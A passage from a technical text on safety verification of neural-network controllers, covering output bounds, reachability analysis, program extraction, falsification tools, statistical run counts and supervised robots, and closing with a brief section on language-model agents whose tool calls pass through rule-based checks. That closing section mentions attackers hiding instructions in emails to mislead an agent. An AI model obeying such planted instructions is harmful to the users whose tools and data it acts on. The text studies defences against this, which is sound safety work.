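Once engineers know which conditions a network must meet, they need evidence about that particular network. The arbitrary-output model contains none, and a complete model is infeasible, but engineers can build a partial model from the network itself. They can compute a range that contains its outputs, extract a short program that imitates it, or infer a state machine from its responses.

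As with the arbitrary-output model, a safety proof about such a substitute carries over to the real controller if the substitute can do everything the controller can do, but close agreement between the two is not enough.

### Bounds on a network's outputs

Suppose a tiny car-following network has one input, x, which is the amount by which the gap exceeds the desired gap, in tens of metres. It has two rectified linear units (ReLUs) and outputs an acceleration a in m/s²:

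h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

a = h₁ − h₂ − 1

An engineer wants to know the range of a when the gap is anywhere from 10 m too short to 20 m too long, so x lies between −1 and 2. Interval propagation passes this range through the network one operation at a time:

- x + 1 lies between 0 and 3, so h₁ does too.
- x − 1 lies between −2 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
- a is lowest when h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, which gives −2, and highest when h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, which gives 2.

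The true range of a is −1 to 1. The computed range is wider because it combines h₁ = 3, which occurs only at x = 2, with h₂ = 0, which occurs only when x is at most 1. Because computed bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, the calculation proves that a never exceeds 2 for any input in the range, but it does not show whether a can exceed 1.5.

Two common methods tighten the result. The first splits the input range. Treating −1 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2 separately lowers the upper bound from 2 to 1.5. The second carries formulas through the network instead of numbers. When x is between 1 and 2, h₁ is x + 1 and h₂ is x − 1, so x cancels out and a is exactly 1. CROWN, the algorithm that Ghalan and colleagues used on their steering networks, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines so that the output bounds remain simple formulas in the input.

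These bounds are computed from the network's weights, so they hold for the real network as long as the deployed code does the same arithmetic. Engineers have to recompute them after retraining. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the annual contest for neural network verification tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eight teams took part in 2025, on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks.

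### Chaining the bounds with the plant

Whether a car crashes depends on a series of commands and on how the car responds to them. Reachability analysis therefore alternates between the network and the plant:

1. Start with a set of possible states.
2. Bound the network's commands over that set.
3. Apply the plant's equations to these states and commands, to get a set that contains every possible next state.
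4. Repeat from the new set. If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as long as the analysis runs.

Small errors in each step of an analysis can grow quickly. Suppose a controller steers a car back to the centre of its lane, and each command halves the car's offset. A car that starts within 1 m of the centre is within 0.5 m after one step. An analysis that stores only ranges has −1 to 1 m for the offset and −0.5 to 0.5 m for the correction. It doesn't record that the correction always points towards the centre, so it has to allow for an offset of up to 1.5 m after that step. After ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre, but the computed range extends 58 m to either side.

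Tools limit this growth by bounding several steps at once, which keeps the connection between offset and correction but takes more computation. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025), larger networks followed a target path more accurately but had looser computed sets. For a planning network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit while the actual paths stayed bounded.

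### ACAS Xu and the limits of single decisions

Much of the early work on these methods used the neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system from the Black-Box Simplex tests. Researchers first proved properties of the networks alone, using solvers such as Reluplex (2017). A typical property is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

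Each such property concerns one decision, and a series of decisions that all satisfy their properties can still lead to a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and showed that an early compressed version of the system was unsafe. Their method rounds the aircraft's state to a grid and works backwards from unsafe states to the states that lead to them.

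*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers a yearly competition for closed-loop verification tools. One of its benchmarks is a related system that uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, to advise a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 ft above another and is descending towards it. The vertical distance between them must stay above 100 ft for ten one-second steps.

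CORA, one of the competing tools, proved this for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s, assuming that the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the least favourable permitted acceleration, only the 19.5 ft/s descent was safe.

At least one of these violations would have happened whatever the networks advised. At 28.5 ft/s, even the strongest climb in the benchmark, at a third of the acceleration of gravity, would leave less than 98 ft after two seconds.

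### Network sizes and time horizons in 2026

Four tools took part in the 2026 competition. The table shows CORA's results on some of the other benchmarks.

| Controlled system | Layers × neurons | Time covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 5 × 20 | 5 s | Proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Proved | 412 s |
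| The same robot, network trained on sets of inputs | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Proved | 2 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 1 × 500 | 10 s | Proved | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

In the docking case, the simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew too large to be useful. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 12 benchmarks as the year before, so the networks did not get any larger. The two robot results suggest training may matter as much as better tools. Training a network on whole sets of inputs, instead of single points, made the proof about 180 times faster.

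The car-following benchmark resembles the motorway car, except that its network receives speeds and distances instead of images. The car ahead slows in response to a command of −2 m/s², the gap starts between 79 and 100 m, and each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 m/s. The proof covers five seconds of this one manoeuvre, whereas the proof that allows arbitrary network outputs covers braking at 6 m/s², every recoverable starting state and a journey of any length.

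Output bounds can still show that the supervisor never intervenes in a particular manoeuvre, which the arbitrary-output proof cannot. They do this by establishing that every reachable state and command would pass the supervisor's check. Engineers could use such results to prove transparency for common situations and leave the rest to the supervisor.

### Programs extracted from a network

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, found the network verifiers of the time ineffective for proving that a controller stays safe indefinitely under complex dynamics. They searched for a simpler controller that imitates the network and is easier to verify. One example is a network that balances an inverted pendulum. The pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright and must never lean by 90 degrees. The search produced a one-line program:

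command = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity

If the pendulum leans to the right and is still moving right, both terms are negative and the program pushes it left.

The search starts with both coefficients at zero and runs the program in the simulated environment. It compares the program's commands with the network's in the states that the program visits, then adjusts the coefficients to bring the commands closer together. It applies a large penalty if the program reaches an unsafe state.

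A solver then looks for a function E of the pendulum's state with three properties:

- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next.

If such a function exists, E can never become positive, so the pendulum can never reach an unsafe state. If the solver fails, the search uses counterexamples to look for a different program.

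Zhu and colleagues point out that this proof does not automatically apply to the network, which may behave in ways that the program does not capture. The proof's value therefore depends on how engineers use the program. If they install it instead of the network, the proof covers the controller in use, but performance may suffer. For instance, a linear program may be able to make a robot stand up but not walk efficiently.

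Zhu and colleagues keep the network and use the program as its fallback controller. The states where E is zero or negative are the recoverable set R in the earlier induction, so safety does not depend on how well the program imitates the network. Imitating the network should make interventions rarer, and in the pendulum simulations the program never intervened. Across their test systems, the check typically added at most a few percent to the running time.

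This arrangement also helps when the requirements change. If the pendulum becomes part of a vehicle that must not lean more than 30 degrees, engineers can search for a new program and keep the old network. Zhu and colleagues found this much easier than training a new network.

Using the program to predict the network is much riskier. If the two agree on 99% of decisions and make ten decisions a second, they disagree about six times a minute, and the proof does not cover what happens then. To make the prediction sound, engineers would have to show that the two commands differ by at most a fixed amount in every reachable state. They would also have to prove that the program stays safe under any change to its commands up to that amount. Bounds on the network's output could establish the limit, but only if the network is small enough for those bounds to be computed.

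*Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020) describes two kinds of use for a decision tree extracted from a trained network. The paper calls the network a wizard and the tree a magic book. The tree chooses an action through a series of simple questions about the state. In one application, a synthesis program uses the tree to build a stand-alone controller that is correct by design and keeps much of the network's performance.

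In the other application, a bounded model checker, which searches runs up to a fixed length, uses the tree to find runs of the plant under the network's control. Users can study these runs to judge the network or direct further training. If a predicted run ends in failure, an engineer can replay it with the real network to check whether the failure occurs without relying on the tree, but a search that finds no failures still depends on the tree's accuracy.

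### Automata learned by asking questions

A controller with memory can respond differently to the same input at different times. For example, a planner may change its behaviour after the supervisor rejects several commands. Black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed in 1999, infers a finite state machine from such responses without looking inside the controller.

Suppose a planner receives either "accepted" or "rejected" in each cycle and returns a good or bad command. Engineers assume that it never returns two bad commands in a row. A run of the method might go like this:

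1. The learning program sends every sequence of one or two inputs, and the planner always returns good commands. An automaton with one state explains these responses.
2. A model checker finds that this automaton satisfies the assumption.
3. A testing program sends longer sequences to look for differences between the automaton and the planner. After three rejections, the planner returns a bad command, so the learning program adds states to the automaton.
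4. The model checker finds that the new automaton returns a second bad command after a fourth rejection.
5. The method tries four rejections on the real planner. If the planner returns two bad commands in a row, the violation is real. Otherwise the automaton is wrong, and the learning program corrects it.

*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tests this method on 77 models of real software. The models describe Bluetooth devices, implementations of secure network protocols, and controllers from the company ASML, but no neural networks.

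Most earlier projects ran the model checker only after they had learned the final automaton. When the full model could be learned, checking every intermediate automaton found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries. In the ASML group, where the full model often could not be learned, checking intermediate automata still found 94% of the safety violations. One of these controllers has 3,966 states, but automata with an average of 29 states were enough to show that it breaks five of its 17 requirements.

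The violations are certain because the method confirms each one on the real system. A run that finds no violation proves much less, because the planner could still fail after its thousandth rejection, however many sequences it has passed. If engineers know an upper limit on the planner's number of states, they can calculate how long a sequence must be to expose any difference, as with the complete tests for generated supervisors. Pellen and colleagues consider such a limit typically unrealistic for a black-box system.

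Even with a limit, the number of tests grows quickly. Some of the systems accept up to 200 different inputs, so trying every sequence of two inputs from one known state can take 40,000 tests, and trying every sequence of three can take eight million.

Neural controllers add another problem, because the method needs a finite list of inputs. If the input "short gap" always stands for 20 m, the automaton describes what the network does at 20 m but not at 19 m. The method also adds little for a network without memory, which always gives the same output for the same input. Its automaton has one state and amounts to a table of responses.

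### A generated image in place of the camera

Bounding the outputs of a network that steers by camera requires a description of the images it might receive. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network, called a generator, to stand in for the camera. Their system keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre of a runway, using greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels.

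The generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two extra numbers, and produces an image that the camera might record there. The extra numbers represent variation that the position and heading do not determine, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. During training, a second network learned to distinguish generated images from those of a flight simulator, and the generator learned to produce images that the second network misclassified.

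Joining the generator to the controller creates a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each cell, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. The analysis was inconclusive for some starting states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

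If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds. The set of reachable cells then stops changing, which proves that the aircraft stays in that region indefinitely.

All of this applies only to images that the generator can produce. An alternative version of the generator appeared to produce only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out views that contain a dash. Katz and colleagues also found that extreme values of the extra numbers often produced unrealistic images, so they narrowed the range of these numbers from ±1 to ±0.8. The proof does not cover the images this removed, including any realistic ones.

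The generator's coverage was tested by computing the distance from each of 10,000 training images to the nearest image it can produce. In the worst case, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly different angle in the two images. This suggests that the generator can closely match the training images, but a network can react strongly to a small change in its input.

The proof would apply to the real camera if every real image lay within a known distance of a generated one and the proof allowed for any pixel change up to that distance. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated images with pixel noise to future work. Their images all come from a simulator and one 200-metre stretch of runway, so they provide no evidence about other runways or times of day.

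### Steering through fog of every strength

Ghalan and colleagues' blended images form a much smaller set than the images a generator can produce. At each position, one number sets the strength of the fog, from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). Because the images vary so little, they could bound the outputs of much larger networks than those in the closed-loop competition. However, they bounded single steering decisions at recorded positions and did not compute where the car would go next.

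They used a separate calculation to relate steering errors to lane keeping. If a car with wheelbase L travels at speed v with a constant steering error δ, in radians, it moves sideways by v²T²δ / (2L) in T seconds. At 20 mph, with a wheelbase of 3 m and T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees moves the car 0.67 m, which is all the room it has on either side. They chose 1.85 s by fitting it to simulated laps on the highway. A network passes if its average error over the lap stays within 0.84 degrees. The test uses the average because brief errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

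The verdicts matched the simulated driving in 10 of the 12 tests with fog, night or low sun. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the network failed the check, because fog or darkness that varied along the road could have pushed the average error past the limit. Real fog varies along a road, so these failures may be useful warnings. The networks passed in clear weather, but this result is uninformative because the method measures every error relative to the clear image.

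On the urban road, a network trained only on clear images had an average error of 69% of the limit in full fog, but 101% at a fog strength of 0.41. A check at full strength alone would have missed the excess error. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test conditions. But the simulated car left its lane in full fog, where the calculated error was within the limit, so the larger error at an intermediate strength does not explain the failure.

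It seems more likely that the average hid a large error on part of the road, or that the car drifted to positions missing from the recorded images. The steering bounds are proven for the blended images, but the prediction that the car will stay in its lane is only an estimate based on those bounds, and here it was wrong at full strength.

### Verifying what follows the planner

Generative motion planners produce whole paths from images, written instructions or other data. Many have too many parameters, in the millions, for useful bounds to be computed. Nath and colleagues verify a small network that steers a robot along the planner's paths, and leave the planner itself unverified. In most of their tests, this tracking network has two hidden layers of eight neurons each.

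Before the robot starts work, software samples paths from the planner. For each path, it computes a region that contains every position the robot could reach while following that path, given a range of starting positions and limits on disturbances. It stores the path only if the whole region avoids obstacles and ends at the goal. During operation, the planner proposes a path and the robot follows the most similar stored path.

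The proof covers the real robot because the planner can only select among verified paths. This resembles the certified set of accelerations for the motorway car, except that the robot follows the nearest stored path instead of rejecting a proposal, as the car's supervisor would. In a simulated test with a vision-language model as the planner, the robot was safe in only 16% of 50 trials when it followed the model's paths directly. With the library of verified paths, every run from the same starting region was provably safe.

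The size of the library affects how closely the robot follows the planner's proposed paths, but not the robot's safety. If one sampled path in ten is close enough to the path the planner will propose, 30 samples give at least a 95% chance of having a suitable one, provided that it and its close neighbours are safe to follow.

The calculations cover 100 steps, or 5 to 10 seconds of motion. They took 101 seconds for a simulated wheeled robot and 36 minutes for a quadcopter in three dimensions, so engineers must run them in advance. The result depends on an accurate model of the robot's motion and on known obstacles. If the obstacles move, software can recheck a set of stored regions in about 0.12 seconds. Without that check, the planner might propose a detour around a person who has stepped in the way while the robot follows a stored path straight to them.

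## Running the real controller against the supervisor in simulation

Engineers can run the network itself with the supervisor's deployed code in a simulated car and observe how the two behave, rather than replacing the network with bounds, an extracted program or a learned automaton. The results are less general because each run covers only one course of events.

### One run in closed loop

For the motorway car, each cycle of a run has five steps:

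1. The simulator produces a camera image and radar readings from the current positions and speeds.
2. The network computes a proposed acceleration from the image.
3. The supervisor checks the proposal and sends an acceleration to the simulated engine and brakes.
4. The simulator moves both cars forward by a tenth of a second.
5. A logging program stores every signal that crossed the interface, with its time, together with the true gap and speeds.

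The loop is closed because each command changes the next image. A 30-second run has 300 cycles. After the run, a separate program checks the trace against the requirements, such as the fallback deadline and G (gap > 0).

The checking program should use the true gap, which is available only in simulation, because the radar may be wrong by a metre. If the program relied on the same radar readings as the supervisor, an error that caused a collision could also hide the collision from the program.

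### Why replaying recorded logs is weaker

Developers often have many hours of recorded driving, which they can easily feed through the network and the supervisor. This is a good test up to the supervisor's first intervention. It uses real images and sensor noise, and it shows how often the supervisor would have stepped in during ordinary driving.

Once the supervisor overrides a command, the recording no longer matches what the car would do. Suppose the recorded car accelerated at 2 m/s², but the supervisor rejects this command and brakes at 6 m/s². One second later, the braking car would be 8 m/s slower than the recorded one and 4 m further back. The log still supplies images from the recorded position, so the network responds to a view that the braking car would not have had. The rest of the replay therefore can't show whether the intervention would have prevented a collision, or what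 the network would have proposed next.

The network's proposals after the supervisor intervenes can affect whether the system completes a task. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a safety filter around a learned policy that moves a robot arm. The filter sometimes avoided an obstacle by lifting the arm to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy could behave erratically and fail to finish its task. A log recorded without the filter would contain few images from those heights.

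### Scoring a trace

A simple pass or fail treats a run in which the cars came within a centimetre of each other like one in which they stayed 50 m apart. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the difference. It adds time limits in seconds to the operators of temporal logic, and it gives each trace a score, which is positive if the trace meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules:

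- A comparison such as gap ≥ 10 scores the margin, gap − 10.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, so "or" takes the higher.
- G takes the lowest score in its time interval, and F takes the highest.

Suppose the gap must stay at or above 10 m for the first five seconds, which in STL is G[0,5] (gap ≥ 10). Two runs give these values:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
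|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: gap (m) | 26 | 21 | 16 | 12.5 | 11 | 13 |
| Run A: gap − 10 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Run B: gap (m) | 26 | 20 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Run B: gap − 10 | 16 | 10 | 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The lowest margin in run A is 1, so the run passes with a metre to spare. Run B scores −2 because the gap fell 2 m below the limit. These scores use only the recorded times, so a brief dip between two readings would go unnoticed. A real log would need a reading in every cycle.

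Requirements that combine different quantities are harder to score sensibly. Suppose the gap must stay above 10 m and the engine must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute. If the margins are 1 m and 300 rpm, the score is the smaller number, 1. It would still be 1 if the engine margin were 3,000 rpm, so the score doesn't reflect how close the engine is to its limit. Dividing each margin by the typical range of its signal reduces the problem.

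### Searching for the lowest score

A falsification tool searches for a violation by picking an input, running the simulation, computing the score and using that score to pick the next input. It stops when a score is negative or when it reaches its limit on runs. For the motorway car, the input could be the starting gap, the fog and the acceleration of the car ahead over 30 seconds.

An acceleration can vary over time in infinitely many ways, so tools usually represent it by its values at a few points. In one standard test problem, a car with an automatic gearbox must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe an input by seven throttle values and three brake values spread over 50 seconds, which turns the task into a search over ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 within the 20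 seconds and a score of +0.42. Full throttle at all seven points gives a peak of 120.2 and a score of −0.21.

The first of these inputs passes, but its low score directs the search to similar inputs. The slope of the score can change suddenly, because a small change in the input can move the worst moment from one part of the run to another. Most tools therefore use search methods that need only the scores, not their slopes.

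When the simulation includes the supervisor, engineers have to check whether a run with a negative score met the contract's assumptions. The proof assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², so a collision after it braked at 8 m/s² would not contradict the proof. If every assumption held and the cars still collided, the simulated system must differ from the formal model, and trace validation can help find where.

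### The 2026 falsification competition

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition in which CORA verified small networks, also has a category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools. Each tool could make ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt, and the organisers added random inputs for comparison.

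On the gearbox problem, random inputs never produced a violation in ten trials. CRLFal, which trains a network by trial and error to produce inputs that cause violations, succeeded in all ten, after 31 simulations on average. In another problem, five cars drive in a line and must keep gaps of more than 7.5. Random inputs broke this requirement in six of ten trials, after an average of 397 simulations in those six. CRLFal succeeded in every trial, after an average of 40.

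GLLMPro, which gets its inputs from a language model, found the gearbox violation with its first simulation in all ten trials. The prompt contains the requirement and the original signal names, and names like "throttle" and "speed" suggest an obvious first input to try. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, who use the same idea, report that their tool needed the fewest simulations on 14 of 21 requirements and usually succeeded with the first one on six of them. These problems have been public for years, so they may have been in the language models' training data. A new supervisor with unfamiliar signals would be a fairer test.

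Two of the problems contain neural controllers. One controller positions a levitating magnet, and random inputs exposed a violation in every trial, after an average of 277 simulations. The other is a recurrent network that regulates a steam condenser. No tool reported a violation for it, but this doesn't prove that the condenser is safe.

Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner, partly because several teams attempted only some of the problems. The tools also need different amounts of human help. For ATheNA, engineers studied each model and wrote hints by hand, such as to keep the lowest throttle value as high as possible.

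### What a clean set of runs supports

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this probability is still 5% is about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022), in *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems*, use the general form of this rule,

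N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

where ε is the failure rate and 1 − β is the confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes about 6,900 clean runs.

The rate is per run, so if each run lasts 30 seconds, 0.1% allows one failure in about eight hours of such driving. A single failure among the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to 0.16%. As with road testing, engineers who then repair the fault or retrain the network have to start counting again.

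The bound also depends on how engineers chose the scenarios. In the gearbox problem, ten random trials of 1,500 simulations each produced 15,000 runs without a failure, which supports a failure rate of at most 0.02% for random pedal movements. But a driver who holds the throttle down for 20 seconds breaks the requirement every time. Runs selected by a falsification tool are not a random sample, so engineers need one set of runs to find faults and another to estimate how common they are.

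One competitor, Part-X, searches for violations and also estimates the share of inputs that fail, by dividing the input space into regions. For the gearbox problem, its 95% upper bound on that share was 0.056%. For the five cars, the bound was zero, although Part-X had found violations in all ten trials. Based on the published averages, random inputs produced a violation about once in 1,400 simulations. Such estimates therefore need to be checked against plain random sampling.

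### Predicting the next run's score

The 3/n rule uses only the number of failures, while conformal prediction also uses the scores. Suppose engineers run 99 random scenarios and compute a minimum-gap score for each. A hundredth run from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest five and a 95% chance of scoring at least as high as the fifth lowest of the first 99. If that fifth-lowest score is 2 m, engineers can predict with 95% confidence that the next run will stay at least 2 m above the minimum gap.

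Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. For K runs and a permitted error probability δ, count up from the lowest score to position

K + 1 − ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With fewer than 19 runs and δ = 5%, this position is zero, and there is no bound. The rule needs no knowledge of the network, the plant or the shape of the distribution of scores.

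The main condition is that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same results is equally likely. A new version of the network breaks this condition, as does a change of season if the scenarios came from summer driving.

Conformal prediction also gives a weaker guarantee than the 3/n rule. If 999 runs all pass, the next has a 99.9% probability of scoring at least as high as the worst of them. That probability is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that engineers might have drawn, including lucky ones that missed the bad scenarios. The 3/n rule needs 3,000 runs for a similar figure because it limits the chance of being misled by a lucky set to 5%.

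### Extending a run to its neighbours with DryVR

Neither method covers all the starting states between the ones engineers tried. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) describes DryVR, a tool that can cover them if neighbouring runs stay close together. It first simulates a sample of runs and learns how fast two runs can drift apart. The result is a factor c·e^(γt), which is an upper bound on the distance at time t between two runs that started one unit apart.

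Suppose the learned values are c = 1.2 and γ = 0.05 per second. After ten seconds the factor is 1.98. A run that starts with a gap of 40.5 m then covers all starting gaps from 40 to 41 m, because runs from those gaps stay within 0.99 m of it during that time. If the gap in the simulated run never falls below 3 m, the gap stays above 2 m in all of them.

DryVR covers the whole range of starting states with such neighbourhoods. If the widened trace around one run touches an unsafe state, the tool splits that neighbourhood into smaller ones and simulates again. It stops when every neighbourhood is safe or when a simulated run is itself unsafe.

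In the main example, two cars travel at 30 m/s and the one in front brakes. Fan and colleagues divided starting gaps of 40 to 50 m and reaction times of 0.7 to 2.4 seconds into 170 combinations of small ranges. For each combination, DryVR either proved that the cars stay apart or computed an upper limit on the collision speed. With a gap of 40 to 41 m and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the limit was 17.5 m/s. The average, weighted by how likely each combination is, was 2.86 m/s.

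The proof depends on the learned factor being correct. With 300 sample runs, the theory gives 95% confidence that the factor works for at least 99% of starting states. Fan and colleagues found that a few dozen runs were enough for typical car models. The cars in their example followed fixed braking profiles, so the example does not show how well the method would work with a neural network that reacts to images.

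A supervisor can also make two neighbouring runs diverge abruptly, because it accepts a command when the gap is just above its threshold and brakes when the gap is just below. DryVR handles this by treating the simulator as a black box within each mode and having the engineer supply the rules for switching between modes. A conventional supervisor's code already contains those rules.

### Openpilot and runs that cannot be repeated

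In 2022, Weng and colleagues showed that the same starting state can lead to both safe runs and collisions in simulation, which makes scores and neighbourhoods harder to interpret. They tested openpilot, the driver-assistance system whose recordings appeared in the Certified Control experiments, in the CARLA driving simulator. They used 48 scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, in which the car ahead is stationary, drives at a constant speed or brakes, and ran each one ten times.

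Openpilot's developer states that the system is not designed for emergency collision avoidance, so the collisions themselves are unsurprising, and the software has changed since. The variation between identical tests is the more lasting result. It affects what a single trace can establish:

- A collision still proves that a collision is possible from that state, but a second run may not reproduce it.
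- A clean run proves only that a safe outcome is possible. If a scenario ends in a collision 20% of the time, ten clean runs in a row still happen about one time in nine.
- One clean rerun after a repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked. At the same 20% rate, it would take 14 clean runs to reach 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

Ten runs of one scenario without a collision show only that the collision rate is below 26%, at 95% confidence. Random variation also makes falsification tools less reliable, because a lower score may be due to chance rather than the new input. DryVR's method fails outright, because no factor can limit the distance between two runs that start in the same state and end differently.

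Weng and colleagues responded by searching for a set of starting states instead of judging single scenarios. Their program samples starting states, removes those that lead to collisions, and stops once enough consecutive runs stay inside the remaining set. For openpilot, they had the car ahead drive at a constant speed and accepted a 10% chance of leaving the set, at 99.9% confidence, which requires 66 consecutive runs inside it. The search took 704 runs on average, 142 of which ended in collisions.

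The same search found a fault in a conventional cruise control with emergency braking. Some starting states were unsafe even when the car ahead was far away, because the cruise control accelerated hard while the road was clear and then approached too fast. An engineer who tested only short gaps, assuming longer ones were safer, would have missed the fault.

Engineers can make most simulations repeatable by fixing the random numbers and letting every program finish its step before the clock advances. This makes faults easier to reproduce but removes the timing variations that the real car will have.

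### Learned robot policies with a supervising layer

The robot-arm study shows how far a supervised system can fall short of what was proved about it. Hu and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the gripper from touching the obstacle if the perception software finds the right obstacle and encloses it completely. They then tested the arm in 1,600 simulated benchmark episodes with objects placed in or near its path.

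| Commands the policy gives | Collision-free without filter | Collision-free with filter | Task completed without filter | Task completed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Movement and rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter helps, but the arm still hit something in 22% and 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to perception. The vision-language model that picks the single most critical obstacle sometimes picks the wrong one. The software also discards the outermost 20% of the measured points, which can make an obstacle look smaller than it is. The filter also constrains only the gripper, so it doesn't prevent the rest of the arm from colliding with obstacles.

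None of these collisions contradicts the proof, because the perception errors break its assumptions and it doesn't cover the rest of the arm. Only the closed-loop runs showed how common such collisions are. On the longest tasks, with movement and rotation, the filter raised the collision-free share from 16.5% to 59.8% but lowered the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%, a drop that the averages don't show.

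*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also measured interventions. It turned written laboratory rules, such as which chemicals must not mix, into a supervisor for a simulated robot with a policy learned from demonstrations. The intervention rate was 3.2% in a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour and at most 0.5% in ordinary tasks. In the pouring task, the supervisor reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. All the success rates for this task are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten episodes per setting. If so, the difference between one success and four could easily be chance.

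In the ordinary tasks, the supervisor itself counted the violations, so hazards outside its rules would not have been counted. For the pouring task, a program independent of the supervisor judged the outcomes, which makes those counts more trustworthy. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe scenarios through the monitors. Even with rules that people had translated and checked, the monitors caught only 54. The other 16 involved hazards that no type of monitor covered, such as reactions that release heat.

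### Timing, overflow and lost messages

Simulation with the deployed code can expose faults that a formal model leaves out. Suppose the motorway car's supervisor stores speed as a 16-bit integer in centimetres per second, with a maximum of 32,767. A speed of 30 m/s is stored as 3,000, but the braking-distance formula squares it, and the result, 9,000,000, is too large. The proof still holds because it assumes numbers have no maximum, but the code computes the wrong braking distance. The first simulated run at motorway speed would probably reveal this.

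The network might usually take 60 ms to process an image but 130 ms when the computer is busy, which makes its proposal too late for that cycle. A simulator that stops its clock while the network computes will never show this timing fault. To find such faults, engineers have to run the software in real time, preferably on the car's own computer, or add realistic delays to the simulated messages.

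Some faults are so rare that ordinary runs will seldom trigger them. If a link loses 1% of its messages at random, three losses in a row occur about once in 28 hours. The 3,000 clean runs of 30 seconds total only 25 hours, so they may not contain any. A 32-bit millisecond counter overflows after 49.7 days, so a 30-second run that starts from zero will never reach the overflow. Engineers can provoke both faults by dropping three messages just as the fallback controller takes over, or by starting the counter close to its maximum.

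Model checking is better at finding rare sequences of modes and messages, such as the repeating pattern that defeats the bad-command counter.

The program that checks the traces can introduce numerical errors too. In the 2026 competition, some throttle inputs lay just below a limit of 61.2 degrees. They were rounded to exactly 61.2 in the exported files, so the organisers' program rejected them as invalid. Another tool examined signals only at separate points in time, and the organisers could not confirm some of the violations it reported.

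Running more simulations will not reveal an error that the simulator shares with the proof. If both assume that the car can always brake at 6 m/s², the simulated car will stop in time even on wet roads where a real car might not.

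## Language-model agents behind rule-based checks on their actions

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are functions in other software that look up orders, send emails or pay refunds. The model requests an action by writing a tool call, which contains the tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number. Conventional code reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. If that code also checks each call against fixed rules before running it, the system has the same structure as the one in the car. The language model is the learned controller, the checking code is the supervisor, and the tools and their databases are the plant.

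As with the car, the safety proofs cover any output the model might produce, so they hold even if an attacker misleads the model with instructions hidden in an email.

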